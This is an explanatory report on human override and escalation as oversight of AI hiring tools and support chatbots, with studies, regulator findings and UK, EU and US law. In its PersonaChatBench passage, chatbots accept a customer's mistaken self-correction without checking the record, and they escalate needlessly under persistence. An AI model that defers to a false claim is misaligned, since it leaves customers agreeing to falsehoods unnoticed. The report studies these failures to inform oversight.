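# Human override and escalation as oversight of AI in hiring and customer support

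## How override and escalation work in hiring and customer support

Human oversight of AI means giving a person the power to check, change or take over what an AI system does. In hiring and customer support, it usually takes the form of override or escalation. In an override, a person rejects or changes the system's recommendation or decision, as when a recruiter interviews an applicant the software scored poorly. In an escalation, the system passes a case to a person because the customer asked, a rule triggered the transfer, or the system's confidence was low.

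The provider is the company that develops the AI system, and the deployer is the employer or business that uses it. One firm can be both. Airbnb, for example, built the support assistant it uses with its guests and hosts. Employers more often buy a hiring tool from another company. The provider then designs the interface the recruiter sees, and the deployer decides how many applicants the recruiter must review in an afternoon.

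New AI rules often call for a human with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who that person is or how to make the arrangement work. A deployer can appoint someone and give them an override button without any decision ever changing. Anyone setting up or judging this safeguard therefore needs to ask what conditions would let the human change outcomes.

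Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely between surveys. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that 27% of their organisations used AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in human resources. The 27% figure is probably high for the average firm. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, estimated that 18% of firms used AI in any business function, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

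The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that use of company support chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022, but what customers want from AI has changed. Of those who use generative AI, 58% have had it complete a task for them, and Gartner expects companies to need chatbots that can book an appointment or update an account as well as answer questions.

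### A tool that ranks job applicants

*Recruitment rewired*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an unusually close view of these tools in use. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers volunteered, so the worst-run processes may well be missing.

The *Key findings* chapter of that ICO report gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. With a scoring tool, such a recruitment drive runs roughly as follows.

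1. The recruiter sets up the role and gives weight to traits that suit it, such as being adaptable or resourceful.
2. Applicants answer yes/no questions, known as "kill questions", about requirements such as the legal right to work in the UK. A wrong answer ends the application automatically.
3. The remaining applicants send in a CV, answer interview questions in writing or take a psychometric test. The tool turns this material into a score for each of them, and may colour it red, amber or green.
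4. A hiring manager opens a dashboard of scores and picks who goes forward. Here a human can enter *before the decision takes effect*. An override at this step means advancing a red applicant or turning down a green one.
5. The employer sends out the rejections. A human can enter again *afterwards*, if an applicant contests the result.

Step 1 also involves human judgement, but the ICO does not count it as oversight because it happens long before the tool scores anyone and cannot change a particular result.

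Nearly everything depends on step 4. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the report, includes a case study of a manager whose training said to review every score. The manager concentrates on the green applicants, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. For the reds, this is rubber-stamping, which means approving an AI output without considering whether it is right. In a contrasting example, a recruiter goes through every applicant's score and answers, with the CVs to hand, and only then decides. Both people click the same buttons, and a log of their clicks might look much the same. (Whether either review satisfies the law is a separate matter, with its own tests.)

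Workload and automation bias could explain the manager's behavior in the case study, even if the manager isn't lazy. Reading 10,000 applications for three minutes each would take a recruiter 500 hours, and the employer bought the tool to avoid that work. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information contradicts it. In a University of Washington experiment that HR Dive reported, people choosing between equally qualified applicants followed a severely biased AI's suggestions about 90% of the time.

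Some employers skip step 4 for the people they reject. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) summarises an American poll of hiring managers, in which 65% said AI rejects applicants before any human reviews them. The 65% figure is somewhat doubtful because the same poll found 73% of hiring managers using AI in hiring decisions, far above SHRM's figure for recruiting.

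According to Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go*, most employers that take part in its recruiting benchmark emphasise to candidates that humans make the final hiring decisions. This can be true for the 100 people who get the jobs, but it doesn't cover the other 9,900, most of whom may have been rejected at a stage where no one opened their file.

An applicant in that position can still use step 5. According to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO expects employers to let candidates contest automated decisions and ask for human intervention. The ICO found that many employers already had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision. But many of those employers did not believe they were making automated decisions, so their privacy notices did not mention them to candidates. A candidate who does not know that a low score decided the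 outcome will find it hard to contest.

### A chatbot that can act on a customer's account

In the usual customer support arrangement, according to *Learning When to Automate* (2026), a chatbot takes every request first and passes it to a human only when the automated response is insufficient. Airbnb's assistant is one example. It handles millions of conversations a month in 11 languages, according to *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

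When a guest writes that she needs to cancel a stay, the system screens the message for safety and translates it if necessary. A large language model then looks up information such as her reservation, the listing's cancellation policy and the state of her payment, in a loop of at most three steps. It chooses whether to answer, ask a clarifying question, offer her a structured cancellation or refund flow, or send her to a person. A second, smaller model writes the reply and cannot change that choice. The reply goes through automatic checks before the guest sees it. The sequence took a median of 4.8 seconds on live traffic in March 2026.

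At that speed, nobody will read a reply before the guest does, so ordinary messages cannot get the advance human review that hiring depends on. A deployer could still hold a large refund until a person approves it. For everything else, a person has to step in some other way.

Escalation can happen *at the customer's request*. In the Gartner survey, 87% of customers called it essential that companies using generative AI offer a way to reach a human, and Gartner advises against making the AI a compulsory first step for every issue. Reaching a human can take effort. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which more than half admitted trying to get around a chatbot, many by shouting "human" or "person" into the phone. The poll came from Parloa, which sells AI support agents, so the finding seems to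 run against the vendor's interest.

A *system trigger* can also bring in a human. At Airbnb, escalation is one of the tools that the large model can select. Zhao and colleagues replayed about 1,000 real conversation turns and scored 97.3% of the model's escalation decisions as correct. That rate is good, but if it held in live use, the model would still make the wrong escalation decision in tens of thousands of turns a month.

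Alibaba used a separate monitoring algorithm. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a field experiment on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. An AI agent handled standardised requests there, while human workers supervised those chats and dealt with other customers themselves. The algorithm flagged chats when a request exceeded the agent's abilities or when the customer showed frustration or doubt. Workers could also step in on their own judgement. The 11,069 chats that the agent handled divided like this:

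| How a human entered | Share of chats |
|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% |
| Algorithm flagged a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% |
| No human entered | 35.0% |

About four in five takeovers began with the algorithm, even though every chat had a supervisor who could have stepped in sooner. Wang and colleagues do not separately count customers' requests for a person. The AI agent is more than two years old, and a current one would presumably need a human to take over less often. The algorithm's share of takeovers seems more likely to last, since workers in the experiment had about three chats open at once and could not watch them all.

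*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into programs that can check an AI's behaviour, includes a usable test for whether a customer support reply counts as escalation. A reply counts if it transfers the customer to a live agent, opens a ticket that a human specialist will handle, or tells the customer that a human will be in touch. Giving out a phone number, an email address or a link to the general support page does not count, because the customer then has to start again.

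Finally, the customer can come back *afterwards* to dispute a charge or say that the problem persists. Across all the Taobao chats in the study, including those that humans handled from start to finish, 43% led to another contact about the same issue within seven days.

### Who has to notice the error

The two deployments differ mainly in how a mistake reaches a person. In hiring, a person is already involved but has to notice errors without being alerted, and a wrong score looks just like a right one on the dashboard. In support, the customer or the system has to call a person in, so even someone excellent at spotting errors may never see the case. Alibaba's supervisors are a partial exception because they could notice errors unprompted as well as be called in. A hiring tool could similarly flag borderline scores for a closer look, but the dashboards that the ICO describes mostly leave the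 manager to choose which candidates to review.

Each arrangement is bad at catching one kind of error. In hiring, that error is ranking a good applicant low. An interview will probably expose a weak applicant whom the tool ranked high, but a strong applicant ranked low goes to work somewhere else, and the employer never learns of the mistake. A recruiter can therefore use a tool for years, see mostly decent people at interview, and come to trust it without seeing the strong applicants it ranked low. Employers seem to suspect this. CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports that 47% of respondents in the poll behind WICPA's figures said AI may have filtered out candidates, but they are guessing, because they rejected the people they would have needed to check.

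In customer support, the most worrying error is a confident wrong answer, because the customer believes it and the system registers no uncertainty, so neither asks for human help. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chatbots on simulated customers of different temperaments, shows one way this can happen. One simulated customer states a fact about their case, then doubts it and corrects themselves. The chatbot should look up the record and report what it shows. In test cases where company policy already required that check, chatbots did so in 85.7% of scored conversations. In the other cases, they did so in only 25.7%, because they accepted the customer's correction and moved on. A real conversation like this would end politely, with the customer and chatbot agreeing on something that might be false.

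The same tests also found the opposite mistake, in which the chatbot handed customers to a human unnecessarily. In cases with an escalation route, one persona that kept talking after the chatbot had given its decision reached a human in 31.2% of conversations, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Graders marked 152 of that persona's 179 handovers as the wrong ending. Persistence can therefore get a customer to a human whether or not the case needs one, while a customer who is mistaken but content stays with the chatbot.

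That makes the 35% of Taobao chats that no human entered hard to interpret. Customers rated them 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale than similar chats that humans handled throughout, but were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's manner rather than to unsolved problems. They may be right, but a customer who never found out that the answer was wrong would also have had no reason to come back.

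## When a recruiter's review counts as meaningful under the law

A recruiter's power to override a shortlist seldom determines an employer's legal position. Under UK and EU data protection law and California's privacy rules, it matters whether a person properly considered the applicant before the rejection took effect. Under the laws in New York City and Colorado, it matters more how much weight the employer gave the tool's output. The EU's AI Act will apply to most hiring tools regardless of how carefully a recruiter reviews their scores.

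### The UK test

The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decision-making (ADM). The new articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment*.

Under Article 22A, in Part 5 of the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rules on automated decision-making then apply if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The ICO considers the rejection of a job applicant to have such an effect.

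The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging the human's involvement must consider how far the decision came from profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The ICO counts suitability scores as profiling, so a recruiter who relies on them will find it harder to show that their review was meaningful. Ministers can also make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

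The same section of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An override button would probably meet that test. Parliament wrote a different test for everyone else, which makes it hard for an employer to argue that the opportunity to intervene is enough on its own.

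The ICO interprets the law as requiring that, before a decision takes effect, the human reviewer has the authority, discretion and competence to change the automated result and considers whether it was appropriate. The ICO's draft guidance adds criteria for the reviewer, including, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

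The ICO's case study of the manager who only glances at red candidates shows that a reviewer can meet some of these conditions without meeting them all. The manager can open a copy of any candidate's answers, and the ICO mentions no limit on advancing a red candidate. The ICO still classes the rejections of red candidates as solely automated.

This conclusion applies only to the red candidates. A green candidate whose answers the manager weighed has had meaningful human involvement in the decision. An amber candidate has had it only if the manager opened the file, so two people who apply for the same job and get the same amber score can have different legal rights. An employer also can't defend the red rejections by pointing to a few red candidates the manager rescued. Those overrides show that the manager had the power to change a result, but they aren't evidence of meaningful involvement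 in cases where the manager never opened the file.

Most employers in the ICO's study called their arrangements decision support, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. It wrote to 16 organisations, which have committed to act on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). A court could reject the ICO's reading of article 22A, but the contrast with the intelligence services test suggests that a court would probably agree on the main point.

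The final guidance does not appear to be out. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft dated 31 March 2026, and the consultation on it closed on 29 May. In August, the law firm Edwin Coe still expected the final version later in the year (*AI and recruitment*). A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is due after that. The ICO was still collecting evidence for the code in the autumn, and companies that make AI agents had until 20 November to submit theirs (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Employers can plan around the draft, but its list of criteria could change.

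### Reviewing everyone or accepting that the decision is automated

An employer that finds itself in the manager's position has two lawful ways forward in the UK. It can make sure that a person meaningfully reviews every candidate at that stage, which takes the decisions outside the ADM rules. Or it can accept that the tool is making decisions and put the safeguards in article 22C in place. These must let the applicant:

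- get information about the decision
- make representations about it
- obtain human intervention
- contest the decision.

For a large recruitment drive, the safeguards are likely to be much cheaper. Compare them with the 500 hours needed to read all 10,000 applications in the earlier example. Suppose that 2% of the 9,900 rejected applicants ask for a human to look again. That makes 198 files, and even at half an hour each they would take about 100 hours. (The 2% is only an illustration, and the true figure will depend heavily on how clearly the employer tells people that they can ask.)

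This route's weakness is that it protects only the people who use it. A strong applicant with a low score has to learn that software made the decision, believe that complaining is worthwhile and then wait for a review, perhaps after the job has gone. Reviewing everyone spares applicants that burden. But if the employer can't realistically pay for 500 hours of reading, a promise to review everyone will probably turn back into glancing at the applicants marked red, who would then get neither a real review nor safeguards. Admitting that the decision is automated and offering a working appeal seems better.

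Employers also can't rely on the safeguards route for some tools. Under article 22B, an employer generally can't make a solely automated decision that rests even partly on "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity. There are two exceptions. The first is for decisions based entirely on data that the person has explicitly consented to the employer using. The second is for decisions that are necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, but only where there is also a substantial public interest. An employer whose scoring tool takes in disability information from application forms should check whether an exception applies before relying on the safeguards.

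Some automatic rejections may fall outside the rules. According to Inside Privacy, the draft guidance excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as accepting one type of payment card and declining another. A yes/no question about the right to work in the UK looks similar, but a suitability score does not, because the tool evaluates the person. The ICO's recruitment report only briefly discusses filters with predetermined criteria, so employers should be cautious about applying this exclusion to a rule like "reject everyone who scores below 60".

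### The EU starts from a prohibition

Article 22 of the EU GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as one example. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that European data protection authorities agreed guidelines in 2017 requiring human involvement to be more than "a token review". The UK test is close to the EU test on this point.

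UK and EU law differ in what happens when a recruiter's review isn't meaningful. In the UK, the employer may still go ahead with safeguards. In the EU, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because few applicants feel free to refuse. Contractual necessity is more promising for employers with many applicants. The 2017 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need full automation to draw up a shortlist. Ten thousand applications for 100 jobs might qualify, but the employer would have to show that no less intrusive method would work, and would still have to offer applicants human intervention and a way to contest the result.

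#### SCHUFA and scores that someone else acts on

Many employers buy applicant scores from a provider, so it may be unclear whether the employer or the provider is making the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a similar arrangement in lending. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated her score, and said it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions.

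The CJEU rejected that division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

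An employer that buys a hiring tool may know just as little about how it scores applicants. If its recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score, the ruling suggests that the score itself counts as the decision, even though a recruiter confirms each rejection. This reasoning may not fully carry over to hiring, because a credit agency runs its own database and sells scores to many lenders, whereas a hiring provider often processes applications on one employer's instructions, which may leave the employer responsible. The CJEU also set no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. Still, since December 2023 it has been a much weaker defence in the EU to say that the provider only recommends and the employer decides.

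#### Uber, Ola and the need for proof

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's human review of four drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and then two members of a risk team made the final decision. Uber also said that its internal protocols required the team to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's findings.

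Uber's review process looks better on paper than most hiring dashboards, and a lower court accepted it in 2021, concluding that the decisions were not fully automated (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case, Uber did not show that the reviews by its Kraków team were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases settled by talking to a driver.

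The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver in person before the deactivation, so the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

The need for evidence of review also applies to hiring. Uber's protocols showed what its reviewers were supposed to do, but the court wanted to know what they had done in these cases. An employer with a policy of reviewing every score but no record of anyone doing so would be in much the same position. The case does not mean that an employer must interview everyone it rejects, because the drivers were losing existing work over an accusation of fraud, where hearing the accused person's side is especially important.

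Ola, another ride-hailing company, lost a companion case on the same day. The drivers wanted information including their "fraud probability scores", their earnings profiles and how Ola allocated rides. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, the court again held that human monitoring must be more than a token act, and that Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision.

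Both cases were mainly about access to information. As *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) discusses, the court limited the right to an explanation of the system's logic to solely automated decisions. This creates an awkward incentive, because a company that proves meaningful human involvement can avoid the duty to explain, even if the algorithm contributed most to the decision. Metikoš objects that people have an interest in an explanation in those cases too, and prefers the broader view that Austria's data protection authority took in 2020. A rejected applicant in the Netherlands can get a less informative answer if the employer claims that a human decided.

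#### What enforcement looks like now

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, attributes the finding to a complete absence of human intervention when Uber's systems deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber is appealing, and a spokesperson said its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Breaching article 22 can be very expensive, but the case gives employers little guidance on borderline reviews because the regulator found no human in the process.

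Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that European data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment decisions as the subject of their joint enforcement action for 2027, so they may soon examine borderline reviews in hiring. They have not yet published their method. Privacy Track sensibly advises employers to check how often reviewers depart from the tool's recommendation, and whether they have the time and information to do so. It also warns about dashboards that hide low-ranked candidates by default, since this can determine who gets through even if the tool never issues a rejection.

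In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the prohibition in article 22 with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that a company may automate a decision even when a human could have made it. PPC Land still described this as a proposal in August 2026, so employers in the EU should work from the existing prohibition.

### The AI Act regulates the arrangement

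Data protection law covers how an employer decided about a particular person, while the AI Act mostly regulates the system and the people who build and use it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses. A tool that profiles applicants stays in that category even if a person carefully reviews its output, so arguing that the tool only assists doesn't help under the Act.

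Article 14 falls mainly on the provider, which must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

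An override button therefore helps satisfy article 14 but does much less to satisfy article 26. If the person with the button has had no training, or has a manager who discourages disagreement with the tool, the employer has a problem under article 26 however well designed the software is. Neither article expressly requires a human to read each rejected applicant's file, so an employer could plausibly meet both and still break article 22 of the GDPR, which also applies.

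These duties start on 2 December 2027. Older articles give 2 August 2026, which was correct until the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment is in force. It also notes that a tool already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 is covered only if it is substantially modified afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an unmodified 2026 hiring tool for years without these duties. This may be less common than it sounds because providers often update their products, but not every update will count as a substantial modification.

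### Three American tests

California comes closest to specifying what a reviewer must do. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring. To count as human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the tool's output, review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who only glances at red ratings would not meet the analysis requirement, even with the authority to change the decision.

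According to Rijo, the California duties apply from 1 January 2027. A covered employer must tell applicants about the tool before using it, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. The employer need not offer an opt-out if applicants can appeal to a qualified human, or if the tool only assesses their ability to do the job, works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules apply only to businesses large enough, or dependent enough on personal data, to fall under the state's consumer privacy act.

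New York City's Local Law 144 has a different scope test. It covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation is "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The city's rules give this phrase a narrow meaning. A tool is covered if the employer does any of the following:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
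- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a human's conclusion.

This produces results that would look odd under British or Dutch law. A recruiter might read every file carefully and still be using a covered tool, because the employer gives the score the most weight. Another employer might give the score the same weight as years of experience and fall outside the law, even if nobody reviews the applicants carefully. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it audited for bias every year and notify candidates, but the law doesn't require a human reviewer.

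Colorado's law has changed the most. Its 2024 AI Act would have let people appeal adverse decisions to a human where technically feasible. The legislature delayed that Act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, including hiring, so it can still cover an employer when a human makes the final decision. After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for meaningful human review, but only where commercially reasonable. Given these changes, an employer should check the current text before relying on any summary, including this one.

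### Is "a recruiter can override every shortlist" enough?

A hypothetical employer uses one process to recruit in all these places. A tool scores 10,000 applicants and marks them red, amber or green. The recruiter can override every shortlist. She reads the green applications closely, opens some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The employer has no appeal route and keeps no record of which files the recruiter opened. Answering these questions in order settles whether its safeguard is enough.

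1. Does the software evaluate people, or only apply a fixed rule? A right-to-work question may fall outside the UK's ADM rules. The colour scores evaluate people, so the employer has to continue through the list for every regime.

2. Did a person consider this applicant's file before the rejection took effect? For the reds, nobody did. The rejections are solely automated in the UK and the EU, and they lack human involvement under California's rules. The power to override does not help in any of the three.

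3. Where someone did consider the file, could that person understand the score, look at other information and change the result? If so, as with the greens, the decision falls outside the UK and EU rules on solely automated decisions and outside California's rules. The ambers have to be sorted file by file.

4. How much did the score count? For the reds it was the only thing that counted, so New York City's law applies, and Colorado's very probably will from January 2027. For the greens, New York's answer depends on whether the score outweighed every other criterion, and Colorado's on whether it materially influenced the decision.

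5. Can the employer prove its answers? It has no record of which ambers the recruiter opened. After the Uber ruling, it would be unwise to expect a Dutch court to take the recruiter's diligence on trust, and the employer should treat the undocumented ambers like the reds.

6. If the decision was automated, what would make it lawful? In the UK, the employer needs the four article 22C safeguards and must check for special category data. In the EU, it needs one of the three exceptions first, most plausibly necessity, and then safeguards. California requires notice, access and either an opt-out or an exception from it. Colorado will require a route to human review where that is commercially reasonable, and New York City requires the bias audit and notices. This employer currently has no appeal route, so it fails in the UK and the EU now.

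7. Will the AI Act cover the tool? If the tool reaches the EU market on or after 2 December 2027, or undergoes substantial modification after that date, the employer will need overseers with competence, training, authority and support for the whole process, greens included. The override function meets part of the provider's duty under article 14. Whether the employer meets article 26 depends on who the recruiter is and how the employer has prepared them, which "can override every shortlist" leaves open.

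## What the law requires when a customer asks for a person

The newest customer support rules cover whether a customer who wants a person can reach one and how long that takes, while the hiring rules mostly cover what a person did before a rejection took effect. California has passed a detailed law, and New York City has proposed a different approach. In the EU, a customer's rights depend on the country and on what the company sells.

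### California's 15 minutes

Assembly Bill 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, became law on 28 September 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text. The Act covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and it protects customers whose account address is in California.

The law is titled "Customer Service Chatbots", but it also covers companies that have no chatbot. An April draft applied only to companies that made a chatbot available in the state, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The final definition drops that condition, and customers can ask for a person on every platform where the company provides customer service. The law therefore still applies to a company that replaces its chatbot with a phone menu.

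The Act covers only services that customers pay for. It excludes "services or parts of services" that have a free option and invite people to upgrade. It's unclear whether someone who pays for the premium version of such a service has any rights under the Act. The words "parts of" suggest that only the free version is excluded, but a company could argue that the whole service is.

Suppose a Californian opens a chat on a Tuesday afternoon to dispute a charge. The Act then works like this.

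1. The company may not present the chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, the company must clearly disclose that it is AI.
2. The customer asks for a person. The company must provide a simple way to do this, and a commonly understood command, such as typing "agent", is enough.
3. The company must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes of the request, or to give the customer a specific appointment within one business day.
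4. Once a person has answered, the company must make a good-faith effort to keep each hold under 15 minutes and all the waiting under an hour, including queues for escalation to someone else.

Step 2 requires less of companies than it did in June, when the feature had to be "simple, clear, and conspicuous", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The final Act requires only "simple". A chatbot with no visible button would probably comply if it transferred everyone who typed "agent", although some customers would never think to type it.

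Step 3 is also weaker than the 15 minutes suggest. The April draft let the customer choose between the next available agent and an appointment. The final Act lets the company choose, so a company could apparently answer every request with an appointment for the next day. That may be fine for a disputed charge but not much help to a customer locked out of an account at an airport.

A late connection doesn't automatically break the law. A company meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. The Act doesn't require records, but a company would be wise to log requests and waiting times. Uber lost most of its Amsterdam case because it couldn't show what its reviewers had done, and a company with no log would have similar trouble showing good faith.

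The rights apply during the hours when the company normally provides customer service. The Act mentions ten hours a day over five days, or eight hours a day over seven. A company whose chatbot runs all night therefore doesn't need to have a person available at 2 a.m. Requests by email, web form or voicemail don't start the 15-minute period. Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. A company with no telephone support on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to add it, as long as customers can promptly reach a person some other way.

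The Act exempts:

- telecoms and water services that comply with the state's own service rules
- hospitals, when they communicate about care or its administration
- consumer reporting agencies
- channels meant only for employees or other businesses.

It also excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and other unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's control.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't explain what counts as one violation. If every customer left waiting counts separately, 1,000 failures could cost almost $10 million. If one badly designed system counts as one violation, the first penalty is at most 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General issue regulations, which could have settled the question, but the final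 text does not. (GovBuddy's own summary still mentions that power, so it's worth reading the Act itself.)

The Act's most important gap is that it doesn't require the "customer service agent" who answers to be able to reverse a charge, see the chat so far or reach anyone who can do more. The agent can be any employee, contractor or other representative who provides direct service or support. A company could therefore comply by connecting every customer within a minute to someone who can't fix their problem.

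#### Food delivery

Customers of food delivery platforms already have a narrower right under a separate California bill, AB 578, which became law on 6 October 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA AB578* (2025). It amended section 22599.1 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which requires the platforms to let customers reach a natural person promptly. "Promptly" is vaguer than 15 minutes, but it leaves less room for a next-day appointment, which would be no use to a customer whose dinner hasn't arrived. AB 1609 adds to a company's duties under other laws, so the largest delivery platforms will have to comply with both.

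### The dispute over time limits

The original plan was much stricter. In January, the bill's author announced that companies would have to provide a live representative by chat or phone within five minutes (Office of Assemblymember Zbur, 2026). The March version also limited any single hold to five minutes and total hold time to ten, according to an April letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business opponents (CalChamber, 2026).

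CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the official summary of each version, which makes the changes traceable. Legislators changed the five minutes to 15 and removed a compulsory complaints process. According to the Assembly committee's April analysis, the new "good faith effort" wording significantly reduces the burden on companies. That version still required companies to estimate the customer's wait and offer a choice of text, email or phone, but legislators later dropped both requirements.

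The obvious problem with the five-minute limit was peaks in demand. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the limits too rigid, which seems right for the March version. Thousands of passengers contact an airline at once when a storm closes an airport, and an airline with enough staff to answer them all in five minutes would have idle staff on most other days. The final Act largely meets this objection, because the storm probably counts as an unforeseen circumstance and the airline can offer appointments. A retailer couldn't call the Christmas rush unforeseen, but it could also offer appointments.

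Opponents also argued that time limits make service worse. CalChamber warned in April of rushed agents making errors and compromising data security. By June each limit was at least three times as long, but CalChamber (2026) still predicted higher costs and potentially worse service. InternetWorks, a trade group quoted in the Senate committee's analysis, said that a 15-minute deadline would push agents to put speed ahead of solving the customer's problem. The amendments did less to address this objection. A manager can shorten the queue by rushing the customers at the front, and the Act measures how long customers wait but not whether their problems are solved. None of the opponents' letters offers much evidence of how large the effect would be.

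InternetWorks also argued that AI support is often faster and better than a person. It feared that offering a chatbot to even a few users would create expensive duties to all users, so companies would go back to static help pages. The final Act removes that incentive, since dropping the chatbot doesn't release a company from the duty.

How well chatbots work depends on the problem. New York City supports its own proposal by citing a 2023 Gartner survey of customers who had used a chatbot. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that these customers got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes. Chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023 and many can now act on an account, so both figures are probably too low for current systems. The gap between routine requests and disputes could still be large, because a dispute often needs someone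 with permission to give money back.

If a company expects its chatbot to solve the problem first, the Act doesn't forbid letting it keep trying while the customer waits for a person, as long as the 15 minutes run from the original request. This seems a good compromise. Some customers will ask for a person when they don't need one, as the persistent simulated customers in PersonaChatBench do, and the chatbot will answer some of their questions before a person picks up.

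The bill's supporters replied that bad automation was already wasting customers' time. The Communications Workers of America, the union that sponsored the bill, described customers stuck in loops of scripted answers. In May the Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026) accepted that automated systems handle routine requests efficiently, but said they struggle with cases that need judgment, and that delays can cut people off from medicines or travel. The Senate committee added that the bill doesn't prohibit chatbots.

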